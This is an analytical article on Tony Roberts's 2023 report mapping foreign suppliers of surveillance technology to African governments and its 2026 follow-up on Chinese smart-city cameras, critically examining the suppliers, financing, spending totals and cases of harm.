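# "Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa": Tony Roberts's 2023 Report and the Surveillance Export Trade

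## What is the report, and how was it made?

Digital surveillance is the use of internet or mobile technology to watch people or to capture their data and communications. African governments buy most of their digital surveillance tools from foreign companies. *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (Roberts, Gitahi and colleagues, 2023) examines which companies sell them, where those companies are based, and what kinds of tool they sell. The Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a research institute in Brighton, England, published the report in September 2023 with the African Digital Rights Network (ADRN), a group of activists, analysts and academics. It has a chapter each on Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia, and another on the trade from the sellers' side.

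Tony Roberts, the editor, and his co-authors looked into suppliers because they held that nobody could design adequate measures against illegal surveillance without knowing who supplies the means for it. In *Digital Surveillance in Africa*, an open-access book that builds on the report, Roberts and Mare (2025) describe the approach as following the money, because people who want to cut off a supply have to know where it starts. The claim is slightly too broad, since a law that makes the police ask a judge before they tap a phone needs no list of vendors. But boycotts, lawsuits against manufacturers and campaigns against export licences do require knowing the suppliers, and those are closer to what Roberts had in mind.

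### Who wrote it and who paid

Roberts is a research fellow at the Institute of Development Studies (IDS). He ran the development agency Computer Aid International before taking a doctorate on digital technology in development, and he co-founded the African Digital Rights Network (ADRN). The network began with a 2020 project that brought together researchers from twelve African countries. IDS counted 30 members in 2021, and Roberts and Mare put the number above 60 by 2025. Roberts has since continued the mapping through a study he edited with Wairagala Wakabi, which Shinn (2026) describes in *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Surveillance in 11 African Countries*.

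In the 2023 report, Patrick Allam and Lawrence Oboh wrote the chapter on Nigeria, and Amira Galal wrote the one on Morocco. The other authors include five who later wrote chapters for the 2025 book: Gifty Appiah-Adjei and Oyewole Oladapo on Ghana, Jimmy Kainja on Malawi, and Sam Phiri and Kiss Abraham on Zambia. Most of them are academics in the region. Phiri, who died in 2024, had also been a permanent secretary in the Zambian government.

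Klovig Skelton and Sheombar (2023) wrote the supply-side chapter, which fills the last 32 pages. Sebastian Klovig Skelton is the data and ethics editor of Computer Weekly, a technology magazine. Anand Sheombar is a researcher at the HU University of Applied Sciences in Utrecht. He once worked as an IT procurement officer, which probably helped with the tender notices.

Institute of Development Studies (IDS) web pages list three different funders. The report came out of a project that ran from August 2022 to September 2023 on a budget of $100,000, and the project's page, *The African Sousveillance Project*, lists Global Dialogue as the supporter. ("Sousveillance" means watching from below, as surveillance means watching from above.) The IDS repository lists Civic Futures as the report's sponsor, while the publication page, *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (2023),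 lists Omidyar Network. Omidyar Network had paid for an earlier ADRN study, so its name may have been carried over, or there may have been more than one grant.

The funders paid for a project that was meant to produce evidence about suppliers and then use it in a campaign to cut off both the supply of surveillance technology and the demand for it. So the authors started from the view that much of this surveillance was illegal, and they wanted the sales to stop. Their position doesn't make the contracts they found any less real, but it could affect what they counted as surveillance technology.

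### From surveillance law to surveillance supply

The view had a basis in *Surveillance Law in Africa* (Roberts, Mohamed Ali and colleagues, 2021). *Surveillance Law in Africa* compared the law in Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Sudan, using nine tests taken from three international documents, including the African Commission's 2019 declaration on freedom of expression. To pass, a country's legislation had to require a competent judge to check, for every surveillance request, whether there were reasonable grounds, whether a less invasive method would do, and whether the scope was proportionate to the threat. The legislation also had to require the state to notify the target at the earliest appropriate time, publish yearly figures and accept independent oversight.

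Constitutions, treaties and domestic statutes all protect the right to privacy, as Roberts (2021) wrote in *Surveillance laws are failing to protect privacy rights*, but governments rely on vaguely worded laws or disregard the law completely. In Egypt, an emergency law in force since 2017 removed the existing protections, and in Sudan, a national security law let state agencies override them. The authors found violations in all six countries but recorded no prosecution of a state employee for illegal spying in any of them.

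This result is a problem for anyone who proposes better laws as the remedy. The 2021 authors recommended a single surveillance law for each country, but conceded that legislation has limited relevance unless the state obeys it. They put more weight on journalists, lawyers and activists who could hold governments to account. They also listed the growing supply of new technology as one of six causes of the erosion of privacy. They admitted that nobody had systematically documented which companies were selling what to African governments, or with what effect, and called for research on it.

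In an interview for Computer Weekly's *Illegal state surveillance in Africa 'carried out with impunity'*, Roberts said that "nobody has a comprehensive understanding" of the suppliers. He said the most direct way to halt the slide into "digital authoritarianism" was to stop the technology at its source in Europe, North America and China. He wanted people in the exporting countries to start campaigns to do this, and the 2023 report was an attempt to give them information they could use.

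### What automation changed

Roberts and his colleagues argue that the issue is urgent because surveillance now takes far less labour. Until fairly recently, it took several people to track one target and to intercept and interpret the target's communications, which limited how many people a state could watch. Once phone calls and messages became digital, software could search all of them for keywords, and watching one more person took almost no extra work. Security agencies could then scan the whole population's communications and assemble a live, detailed file on one individual from calls, texts, internet messages, location and financial transactions.

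Roberts and Mare mention an older Ethiopian system, called 5:1, that shows how the need for human labour used to limit surveillance. It required every fifth person to monitor family and neighbours and report to the state.

Scholars disagree about how much digital technology has changed surveillance. Roberts and Mare quote the sociologist David Lyon, who wrote in 2007 that digital devices only increase existing capacities for surveillance or sometimes alter its character. Roberts and Mare think digital surveillance is different in kind, because automation lets a state profile people who were never under suspicion.

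The argument about cost seems right for the cost per person, but the equipment can still be very expensive. In her foreword to Roberts and Mare's book, Jane Duncan, a professor at the University of Glasgow who works on the oversight of intelligence agencies, writes that few African countries are known to possess the most powerful systems for bulk interception of internet traffic, and that only South Africa has publicly admitted to using them. This is in tension with the book's bolder statements, although other countries may have such systems in secret. Encrypted messaging apps also put some content out of reach of a keyword search. The 2023 report's references to mass surveillance of all citizens' communications describe what the technology makes possible and should not be read as findings about what Malawi or Ghana does every day.

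### The five categories

In the 2021 interview, Roberts spoke of three broad kinds of technology: social media surveillance, signal interception and phone spyware. For the 2023 report, the team used five: social media surveillance, internet interception, mobile interception (including spyware), street cameras and biometric identity systems.

Internet interception lets a government read private emails and instant messages and search them for words such as "bomb" or "protest". One technique is deep packet inspection, in which equipment on the network examines the contents of the small packets of data that make up internet traffic. AI is used to recognise patterns and pick out supposedly suspicious activity in more traffic than staff could read.

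Mobile interception covers calls, text messages, location and data stored on a phone. Some products imitate a cell tower so that nearby phones connect to them. Others are spyware, which an agency secretly installs on the phone itself. The best known is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. Spyware can copy a phone's data without AI, which is more useful for sorting the data afterwards.

Social media monitoring lets a government see what people post, whom they befriend and what they like, and algorithms can use that information to map someone's contacts. The British firms Cambridge Analytica and Bell Pottinger used to sell this kind of work. According to Roberts and Mare, African governments have now bought the technology to do it themselves.

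AI is most visible in safe city systems, which some vendors call smart city systems. Street cameras send video to a control centre, where software compares faces with stored images and reads number plates. Operators can then track a named person or a car through public space in real time.

Biometric identification gives each person a unique number and ties it to a face, iris or fingerprint in a central register, with software to do the matching. A government learns rather little from such a register alone, but the register becomes powerful when officials link it to other records. Roberts and Mare single out three identifiers: the biometric ID, SIM card registration and the bank account. Once an agency holds all three for the same person, it can add vehicle, tax or medical records with little effort, and it can trace a phone number picked up by an interception system directly to a name.

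In the trade press, Biometric Update's *Surveillance report opts for vague biometrics fear over specificity* criticized this last category, saying the authors seemed confused about which applications of biometrics they meant. The criticism has some merit. In their 2021 study, Roberts and colleagues had defined state surveillance by its purpose, as observing or recording done to track citizens, but the five categories sort equipment by type. A national ID register goes into the fifth category because of what a state could do with it, even though it may serve mainly to hand out benefits or check voters. The authors would answer, with some justification, that the linking is already under way, since governments in every country that Roberts and Mare's contributors studied were making phone companies collect identity details from anyone who uses a SIM card. Still, a contract for an ID system is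 weaker evidence of spying than a contract for Pegasus, which matters a good deal when someone adds up the contracts.

The categories also overlap in places. Facial recognition, for example, belongs to both safe cities and digital ID. Sheombar and Klovig Skelton acknowledge in their chapter of the 2025 book that the categories may overlap slightly in practice.

### Desk research and its blind spots

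The team used only public sources: export licence portals, government data sets, procurement notices, company reports and brochures, press releases, academic articles and news coverage. Many surveillance products count as dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military or security uses, and a company often needs a licence from its government to sell them abroad. Where the government publishes those licences, researchers can use them to help trace the trade.

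Sheombar and Klovig Skelton also used databases kept by civil society groups, especially a worldwide repository of surveillance contracts built by Edin Omanovic of the campaign group Privacy International. When a company or ministry had taken a page down, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past versions of websites. For each case they tried to identify the firm, the type of technology, the exporting country and the importing state, checking sources against one another. They began with the five case-study countries and added whatever they found in the sources on the rest of the continent, so the supply-side chapter covers much more of Africa than the other chapters do.

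These records don't all prove the same thing. A licence shows that a government allowed a sale, but not that the sale went ahead. A procurement notice shows what a ministry wanted to buy, and a press release shows what a company chose to publicize. None of them shows whom the buyer then watched, so the authors had to use news reports and accounts of particular arrests.

The Institute of Development Studies presented the report as the first comprehensive study of the supply of surveillance technology to African governments in its press release, *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023). It may well be the first, but "comprehensive" needs some care because its authors write that they set out to detail only the main technologies, companies and contracts. Sheombar and Klovig Skelton (2023) called their findings preliminary in *Follow the Surveillance*,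 a conference paper that appeared that December, and Roberts and Mare used the same word for the report two years later.

Much of the trade is also secret. Roberts said at the launch that the contracts his team had uncovered were only a fraction of the true total. That is plausible, though nobody outside the governments concerned can say how small the fraction is. Britain runs an elaborate public database of export licences, but Sheombar and Klovig Skelton found that its entries obscure exactly what the companies were selling.

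The gaps are unlikely to be random. Sales leave more traces when the seller's government publishes licences or the buyer's country has an inquisitive press. Sheombar and Klovig Skelton, for instance, found too little evidence to call Russia a prominent supplier. Russian firms may sell little surveillance technology in Africa, or they may sell it without leaving much of a public record, and desk research has trouble distinguishing between these possibilities.

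## Who sells which surveillance technology to which African governments?

Each of the main suppliers except Russia has a speciality. Chinese companies mostly sell camera systems for public places. Israeli, Italian and German companies sell phone spyware, while British and French ones sell equipment that intercepts calls and internet traffic. Sheombar and Klovig Skelton found that exporters also have regional preferences. French firms, for example, sell mainly in francophone Africa, whereas British and Chinese firms are active in every region.

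The table follows a summary in their chapter of Roberts and Mare's book, except for the Israeli example, which is a purchase by Ghana. "Established" means researchers report the deal as fact.

| Supplier | Speciality | Main African markets | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Safe city systems, with some sales in every category | Whole continent | Huawei and ZTE cameras in Lagos and Abuja, Nigeria | Established |
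| Israel | Phone spyware | Most countries, except adversaries | NSO Group's Pegasus, for Ghana | Established |
| Italy | Phone spyware | Whole continent | Hacking Team's Remote Control System, for Moroccan intelligence | Established |
| Germany | Phone spyware | Whole continent | FinFisher's control servers, for South African law enforcement | Established |
| United Kingdom | Internet and mobile interception, social media monitoring, political marketing | Nigeria, then Morocco, Ghana, Zambia and Malawi | BAE Systems' Evident, an interception system, for Morocco and Algeria | Established |
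| United States | Social media monitoring, political marketing | Most countries, except adversaries | Dataminr's monitoring of student protests in Cape Town, for South African authorities | Established |
| France | Internet and mobile interception | Francophone countries | Altrnativ's sales to six governments | Alleged |
| European Union | Funding for border surveillance | North and West Africa | Phone-hacking software for the Moroccan police | Established |
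| Russia | Interception of network traffic | Unclear | None | Too little evidence |

The ranking of Britain's customers lists only the five countries that had case studies in the 2023 report. It probably compares just those five, so Britain may have bigger customers elsewhere in Africa.

The French example has the weakest evidence. Altrnativ allegedly sold surveillance technology to the governments of Benin, Chad, Cameroon, the Comoros, Gabon and the Republic of the Congo. Some French companies have hired former French officials to help them do business in francophone Africa, but that doesn't confirm any of the six alleged sales.

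The evidence on Pegasus is also imperfect, because Sheombar and Klovig Skelton's list of African customers omits some states and may wrongly include others. It names ten: Algeria, Egypt, Ivory Coast, Kenya, Morocco, Rwanda, South Africa, Togo, Uganda and Zambia. It leaves out Ghana, which bought the spyware in 2016. It also leaves out Nigeria, although Nana Nwachukwu, who wrote the book's chapter on Nigeria, counts NSO Group among that government's suppliers. One source on Pegasus in Africa was a 2018 study by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that traces spyware infections. But an infected phone in Togo doesn't prove that Togo's government infected it, because governments also hack phones abroad, as Morocco has done.

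"Political marketing" means consultancy that uses data about voters to influence what they believe and how they vote. American and British companies dominate this business, according to the Institute of Development Studies, but Israelis have sold similar services. Sheombar and Klovig Skelton cite reports that Israeli experts helped set up an election "war room" for Botswana's ruling party in 2014. Before Nigeria's 2015 election, Israelis reportedly used hacked emails from Muhammadu Buhari, then the opposition candidate, in a campaign on WhatsApp. Political marketing is hard to classify as state surveillance because the customer may be a party rather than a government, and persuading voters isn't the same as spying on them.

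Every supplier faces competition in its speciality. The American company Honeywell supplied a safe city package to Egypt, and Nigeria has contracts with Australian companies. The Institute of Development Studies reported in 2023 that Huawei and ZTE were taking business from the American and European companies that used to dominate phone and internet surveillance. This could matter more in the long run than the cameras, because both Chinese companies build phone networks, and a company that builds a network is well placed to sell the interception equipment for it.

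Unlike the other suppliers, the EU pays for equipment instead of selling it. It is the main funder of border surveillance technology in Africa, and it wants African governments to stop migrants before they reach Europe.

### What the five governments bought

Nigeria is a leading customer in all five categories of surveillance technology and has contracts with each of the leading suppliers from the US, China, the EU, the UK and Israel, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *Nigeria spending billions of dollars on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023). It also lets far more government agencies conduct surveillance than the other four countries do. This probably accounts for some of the duplication in its purchases, since each agency may want its own equipment.

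Nigeria awarded the Israeli company Elbit Systems a $40 million contract to monitor internet communications. Nwachukwu also mentions Circles, a company that sells phone interception technology, and Stingrays, which imitate cell towers. He cites a 2015 story in the Nigerian newspaper *Premium Times* that reported that the governor of Bayelsa State had acquired hacking tools from an Italian firm.

Governments may deliberately buy from rival powers at the same time. Jili (2026) argues in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short* that most governments don't want strict alignment with either the US or China and would rather draw on several technologies for their own purposes. Nigeria's purchases fit that description well.

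Ghana has concentrated on spyware and a safe city system. Tech Labari's *Ghana Government Spent $5.5 Million On Pegasus Spyware In 2016*, which draws on the 2023 report's Ghana chapter, reports that besides Pegasus, Ghana acquired spyware from two other Israeli companies, Quadream and Mer Group, and interception technology from an unnamed Swiss company. Its security forces also had access to a tool from the Israeli company Cellebrite for getting into encrypted devices. The government said this was a gift from the US, the UK and Interpol. If so, tracing payments would have missed it, because there would be no purchase contract to find.

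Ghana Business News' *How Ghana acquired five kinds of spyware under cloak of secrecy* seems to include the Cellebrite tool and the Swiss technology in its count of five. Neither is strictly spyware. Cellebrite's product, for instance, extracts data from devices the police already hold.

Most of Ghana's known spending went on the safe city system, although the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) published conflicting totals for it. IDS's *Safety and regulating risks* describes Huawei's facial recognition software running on cameras around Accra, in the regional capitals, at ports of entry and at other state sites. IDS's *Ghana's democracy at risk due to use of surveillance technology* (2023) reports that Ghanaians must also give fingerprints or a facial scan for several new identification systems.

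Morocco favours interception. Its agencies have had Remote Control System, Pegasus and Evident, as well as EU-funded phone-hacking software. The Institute of Development Studies says Morocco, the only monarchy among the five countries, has the "unique distinction" of having conducted mobile surveillance of its own king.

Morocco has also spent over $250 million on Chinese safe city systems. That may well be more than it has spent on spyware, which is cheap compared with a network of cameras. Pegasus can copy everything on a target's phone, yet Ghana paid $5.5 million for it, a small fraction of what it spent on its safe city. Ranking technologies by government spending therefore tends to overstate the importance of cameras relative to spyware.

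Zambia bought a Chinese safe city system for over $250 million, which the Institute of Development Studies called a massive upgrade of the country's surveillance capabilities. Zambia is also on the list of Pegasus customers, so cameras may not be its only important surveillance tool.

Malawi spent modestly and was the only one of the five countries to turn down the safe city package that Chinese companies offered. The Institute of Development Studies knew of no technology that the Malawian police use to track phones or listen to calls. But Malawi links its compulsory SIM card registrations to the national digital ID, so officials can identify a phone's owner without buying interception equipment.

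### From camera to control room

Huawei calls its package a "safe city", and its rival ZTE calls its own a "smart city". Either may involve thousands of cameras.

To recognise someone, the software finds a face in the video, converts its features into a list of numbers called a template, and compares that template with those on a watchlist. The police might compile the watchlist from arrest records, passport photographs or a national ID register. Each comparison yields a score for how similar the two faces are. If a score is above a threshold the operators have chosen, an alert appears on a screen in the control room, usually with the live image, the stored photograph, the time and the camera's location. An operator then decides whether the match is right and whether to send officers or follow the person from one camera to the next.

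A lower threshold catches more of the people on the list but produces more false alerts. These can easily outnumber the correct ones because the cameras scan so many faces. Suppose a system checks 100,000 people in a day and wrongly matches one in every thousand, producing about 100 false alerts. If ten people on the watchlist also walk past and the system spots nine of them, only 9 of the 109 alerts, or about 8 per cent, will be correct.

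Number plates are easier for the software, which finds the plate, reads its characters and looks them up in a list of wanted cars or in the vehicle register. Each reading includes a time and place, so the system can build up a record of a car's journeys even when nobody is looking for the driver. Similarly, an operator can take a face from video of a demonstration and search for it in any older footage the control centre has kept.

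### How a tied loan pays for it

A government that can't afford such a system can borrow the money from the seller's country. The news site Semafor describes an arrangement that researchers consider typical. China Eximbank, a state bank that finances Chinese exports, might lend $250 million on condition that the borrower buys cameras from the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision and a control centre from Huawei or ZTE, which would build and service it.

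The government and the vendor usually begin by agreeing on the project and its price. The government then signs an agreement with the bank for a soft loan, which has a lower interest rate or a longer repayment period than a commercial bank would offer. As the work proceeds, the bank typically pays the Chinese contractor directly, so much of the money never leaves China. The government receives a surveillance system and repays the bank over many years from public revenue.

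Sheombar and Klovig Skelton cite a loan to Ghana recorded by AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese lending. According to AidData, China Eximbank provided a $123.4 million "preferential buyer's credit", a loan to the customer rather than the exporter, for the second phase of Ghana's Dedicated Security Information System. Huawei and ZTE installed the video surveillance.

The arrangement appeals to finance ministries because it needs little cash at the start. But the borrower can't invite bids from other countries, which makes it hard to tell whether the price was fair. It also depends on the same vendor for repairs and upgrades, and it owes the full amount even if the cameras do nothing about crime. Export credit agencies elsewhere also make tied loans to promote their own countries' goods, but Chinese banks have offered billions of dollars for safe city packages in particular, which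 helps explain why Chinese companies have done so well in this part of the market.

### The 2026 study of eleven countries

The sequel, *Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, appeared in March 2026. Roberts edited it with Wairagala Wakabi, who runs CIPESA, an African internet policy organisation. The Open Society Foundation paid for the research, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*.

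The study covers Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Only Nigeria and Zambia had chapters in the 2023 report. Members of the African Digital Rights Network wrote the country sections and looked only at systems that monitor public space by recognising faces or number plates. They compiled the spending figures from public accounts, which were incomplete for nine countries and contained no figures for the other two.

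Even so, they found at least $2 billion of spending, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Nigeria had spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. Mauritius has only about 1.3 million people, so it spent roughly $350 per person, compared with about $2 per person in Nigeria.

Chinese companies had supplied all eleven governments. Nyabiage, in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei*, lists Nairobi, Lusaka and Abuja among the cities where governments use Chinese cameras and credit. CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*, which features an interview with Wakabi, treats the whole $2 billion as spending on Chinese-built infrastructure. The Chinese share may be a little lower. In a footnote to their announcement, the researchers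 define the sum as spending on facial recognition and car tracking, and name South Korea, Israel and the US as smaller suppliers of public space surveillance.

The researchers concluded that the systems were spreading without adequate regulation or oversight. Wakabi said surveillance on this scale was not "legal, necessary or proportionate" to the aim of providing security. He wants governments to disclose what they buy and how they use it, assess the effects on human rights and publish the results. Roberts accepts that digital surveillance of terrorists and the most serious criminals can be justified, but he objects to cameras that record everybody.

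The researchers also found no compelling evidence that smart surveillance had reduced terrorism or serious crime in any of the countries. Governments that have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the cameras ought to be able to produce such evidence, though its absence doesn't prove that the cameras don't work. The researchers also say that Zambia and Senegal have no terrorist threat or serious crime challenge that could explain the purchase. That seems too strong for Senegal, which borders Mali, where jihadist groups are active.

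A system's purpose can also change once it is in place. Yosr Jouini, who wrote the section on Algeria, observed that projects introduced as smart cities often became primary tools of the security forces, according to the law firm CMS's *AI Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa*. This is a good reason to pass a law before the cameras go up, because police who already rely on a system have an interest in keeping the rules loose.

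The 2026 study mainly adds breadth to the 2023 report. Four of the five case-study countries in 2023 had bought Chinese safe city systems, and the nine new countries make it much less likely that this result came from the choice of cases. *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, provides outside support. It lists nine African countries that use Chinese-backed smart city surveillance. Five of them (Botswana, Ivory Coast, Ghana, Morocco and South Africa) are not in the 2026 study, which brings the number of countries to at least sixteen.

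The study is less useful for comparing China with other suppliers. Its subtitle is "Mapping Chinese AI Surveillance Across 11 Countries", and if the editors chose countries where they already knew of Chinese systems, they were bound to find Chinese suppliers in all eleven. The focus on public cameras also favours this result, because they are the technology Chinese companies sell most. The study does not cover Israeli spyware or British interception equipment. Jili similarly argues that American policy treats Chinese technology as an exceptional threat when it is part of a worldwide trade in intrusive tools.

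Nigeria's $470 million in the 2026 study of cameras is only about a sixth of the $2.7 billion that the 2023 researchers found in known Nigerian contracts for surveillance of every kind. The two figures cover different periods and the definitions don't match exactly, but most of the money probably went on technology that the 2026 study didn't examine.

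## How well do the spending totals and the claims of harm hold up?

Nigeria's $2.7 billion is the clearest of the 2023 report's spending totals. It covers known contracts from 2013 to 2022, or about $270 million a year. The Institute of Development Studies also gives the total as $12 per Nigerian, which is about $1.20 per person a year over the decade.

The headline figure of $1 billion a year is much harder to reproduce. In its main press release, the Institute of Development Studies said that the five governments together were spending at least that much, and that Ghana, Morocco and Zambia had each spent over $250 million on Chinese safe cities. Spread over ten years, those three sums add $75 million a year to Nigeria's $270 million, making $345 million. Using the full value of Ghana's two camera contracts raises the total to about $360 million, and Malawi bought far too little to account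 for the remaining $640 million.

The gap remains even over a shorter period. In an article that TechCentral republished, Roberts says Ghana spent its $250 million from 2018 to 2021. If Morocco and Zambia spent their money over the same four years, the known contracts come to about $460 million a year.

Roberts doesn't explain in that article how his team arrived at $1 billion, and neither the press release nor the report's abstract includes a derivation. In the abstract, Roberts and colleagues attribute the spending to "African governments" in general. A billion dollars a year is believable for a continent of 54 countries, so someone may have narrowed the claim to the five countries by mistake. But in both Roberts's article and the press release, the figure explicitly refers to those five.

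In their 2025 book, Roberts and Mare cite the 2023 report for a different claim, that African governments together have spent at least $2.7 billion and Nigeria more than $1 billion. This is probably a mistake, since two press releases and Roberts's article give $2.7 billion as Nigeria's spending alone. If Nigeria did spend that much, adding the safe-city projects in Ghana, Morocco and Zambia would bring the total for the continent to at least $3.45 billion.

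Roberts claims that the known contracts are only a fraction of the real spending, because the price of many known contracts isn't public and many other contracts never become public. His team went through more than 2,400 database records for the five countries. They had planned to cover ten countries but dropped Egypt, Ethiopia, Algeria and Tunisia because the work would have put the researchers at risk, and the author on Côte d'Ivoire withdrew for personal reasons.

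All this is good reason to think that Nigeria has spent more than $2.7 billion, but it doesn't justify "at least" $1 billion a year, because nobody knows how large the secret spending is. If the researchers added an allowance for hidden contracts, they should have called the result an estimate. The 2026 study of eleven countries was more careful. As Inter Press Service reported, it gave reasons for thinking the true cost was higher than $2 billion, but its total included only the spending the researchers had found.

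### Ghana's conflicting totals

Ghana's camera contracts are unusually well documented, but the published totals for them disagree. In 2012, the government signed a $176 million contract for Phase 1, covering 800 cameras, with Huawei and another Chinese company, Beijing Everyway Traffic & Lighting Technology. Phase 2, signed in 2018, covered 8,400 cameras. According to the Institute of Development Studies, China's Export-Import Bank provided $200 million for Phase 2 and Barclays Bank of Ghana provided $35.5 million. The two phases add up to $411.5 million.

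| Total for Ghana | Who gives it | What it probably covers |
|---|---|---|
| $184 million | Institute of Development Studies, for all known contracts | Phase 1, Pegasus at $5.5 million and about $2.5 million of smaller purchases |
| Over $250 million | TechCentral, for the safe city in 2018–2021 | Phase 2, perhaps with some extra work |
| $350 million or more | Biometric Update, for public cameras | Unclear, though the two phases together would exceed it |

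The $184 million figure is the most misleading of these because the Institute presented it as the sum of Ghana's known contracts, but it seems to omit Phase 2. Gifty Appiah-Adjei and Oyewole Oladapo repeat the figure at the start of their chapter in Roberts and Mare's book, then list both phases a few pages later. With Phase 2 and Pegasus included, Ghana's known contracts come to at least $417 million. That is about $13 for each of its roughly 31 million people, slightly more than in Nigeria.

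The $350 million figure may be an error. Biometric Update applied it to Nigeria, Ghana and Zambia, whereas the Institute's "over $250 million" was for Ghana, Morocco and Zambia. The $123.4 million Chinese loan that AidData recorded doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because it is for a second phase of a project with a different name.

Dividing the money by the number of cameras gives $220,000 per camera in Phase 1 and $28,000 in Phase 2. Neither figure is the price of a camera alone, because Phase 2 also included 50 number plate readers, a larger data centre with a backup, a video transmission network and video analysis software, and Phase 1 probably paid for much of the basic network. For comparison, Nairametrics' *Nigeria leads Africa's $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment* (2026) reports 35,542 smart cameras in the 2026 study's countries, leaving out at least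 one of the eleven. That is very roughly $59,000 per camera.

A contract also doesn't show how many cameras were installed. The government's figure for the project was 10,000, which is more than the two phases combined. According to The Fourth Estate's *BawumiaSpeaks contradictions on number of CCTV cameras installed* (2021), Vice-President Bawumia claimed in 2021 that all 10,000 were in place, although the national security minister had extended the deadline to that December and blamed the pandemic for the delay.

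### Are identity checks surveillance?

The totals also depend on what counts as surveillance. Biometric Update objected that the report included Ghana's biometric passports and border checks, and the World Food Programme's use of biometrics, without explaining how any of these was surveillance.

Its best example is Dermalog, a German company with a $50 million contract to verify the identity of bank customers for the Central Bank of Nigeria. The system checks a customer's fingerprint to confirm that they are the account holder. It doesn't pick people out in public or identify anyone who hasn't volunteered a fingerprint. Sven Böckler, Dermalog's head of marketing and design, told Biometric Update that banks worldwide use the technology, and that neither vendors nor customers see it as a surveillance tool.

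Böckler has an obvious interest in saying so, but his argument rests on a real technical distinction. The bank only needs to verify an identity, which software does by comparing a fingerprint with one stored record. The police would want to identify unknown people, which requires searching the whole register.

Biometric Update is unclear about whether the report includes the contract. It first lists Dermalog among companies that the report doesn't mention, then describes the bank contract as the only Dermalog project in it. If the $50 million is part of Nigeria's $2.7 billion, removing it lowers the total by less than 2 per cent. But whether to count similar contracts could change a continental total a great deal. Digital ID systems across Africa cost at least $1 billion to install, according to a later African Digital Rights Network study summarised in Citizenship Rights in Africa Initiative's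 *Biometric Digital-ID in Africa*.

The researchers count biometric registers because officials can link them to other records, which has already happened to some extent. Ghanaians have needed the biometric Ghana Card for both mobile phone and banking services since July 2022, as Appiah-Adjei and Oladapo note. In Botswana, the Gaborone city council has connected its facial recognition cameras to the national ID database so that the software can name people as they walk past, according to Tech-ish (2025). Tech-ish also describes a biometric register in Senegal that the EU funded with €28 million, ostensibly for civil registration, though the programme's documents mention identifying Senegalese migrants to send them home.

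These links justify the report's coverage of registers, but not every fingerprint reader is surveillance equipment. A fair total for surveillance spending would include the Dermalog contract only if Nigeria's security agencies can search the fingerprints. Otherwise, the contract belongs in a separate total for identity systems.

### The people in the case studies

The case of Solomon Akuma, a Nigerian pharmacist, is the weakest example of harm from imported technology. Police arrested him in April 2020 over a social media post about President Buhari and his chief of staff, and held him for three months without trial. Prosecutors later charged him with terrorism, sedition and threatening the president's life. By the Institute of Development Studies' account, the detention was a serious abuse. But the Institute doesn't connect the arrest to any monitoring system that Nigeria had bought, and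 anyone can read a public post without one.

According to the Institute, Omoyele Sowore, a Nigerian activist and former presidential candidate, found in January 2022 that the government had deactivated his biometric identification. He lost the use of his national ID, voter card, passport and driving licence, so he couldn't travel, drive or vote. If this is right, officials used a working ID system against an opponent without needing to watch him. The case supports the researchers' worry about linked registers much better than the bank contract does, although the Institute doesn't name the system's supplier.

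In Malawi, police arrested the investigative journalist Gregory Gondwe in April 2022. He said they had been following his phone conversations and knew exactly where he was. No police tracking technology was known, so the Institute of Development Studies suggested that compulsory SIM registration might have helped. But the police would still have needed location data, perhaps from the phone company. They also took his phone, and a few weeks later someone hacked the website that published his work. A link between these events is plausible but only inferred.

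The account of the Ghanaian editor Emmanuel Ajarfor Abugri is the best corroborated of the four. Officers from the National Security Ministry arrested him and a colleague, Emmanuel Yeboah Britwum, in June 2019 and held them for days. *US, UK, Interpol give Ghana phone hacking tools*, from the Committee to Protect Journalists, says the officers searched the men's phones and computers for the sources of a story about the minister. The officers took Abugri's devices to an "IT room" and forced him to hand over his passwords.

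The officers had the passwords, so they didn't need a hacking tool. The American ambassador had given Ghana's police Cellebrite equipment a month earlier, but nothing in Abugri's account shows that anybody used it on his devices. The Institute states as fact that security agents tortured the two journalists, but CPJ reported it as an allegation in Abugri's lawsuit. The Institute also says Abugri got his phones back and the police kept the laptops. In 2020 he told CPJ that the police still had his phones and tablets, and that the ministry had his computer. He may have recovered the phones later.

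Of the four cases, only Sowore's clearly involved a digital system, which was an identity register. The Ghana Business News interview with the researchers contains more examples that show repression but not surveillance. The report's Ghana chapter describes an attack that killed an activist and the shooting of two protesters, and notes that such cases coincided with growth in the government's stock of surveillance technology. This timing is weak evidence that surveillance played a part, particularly because soldiers were shooting protesters long before facial recognition was sold.

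### Stronger evidence from phones

Appiah-Adjei and Oladapo looked for better evidence in Ghana by interviewing five people who believed they had experienced illegal digital surveillance. One described an anonymous call from a security official who asked about a private phone conversation and explained that certain topics set off the monitoring. If his account is accurate, somebody was intercepting his calls, but it doesn't show what technology they used.

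Other interviewees relied on a code that checks where a phone forwards calls. The code only shows where calls go when the phone is unreachable, which is often the network's own voicemail, so an unfamiliar number is weak evidence of surveillance. After the police had held his phone, one man found his WhatsApp account linked to an unknown computer. That is more worrying, but anyone holding an unlocked phone can link its WhatsApp account to a computer without spyware.

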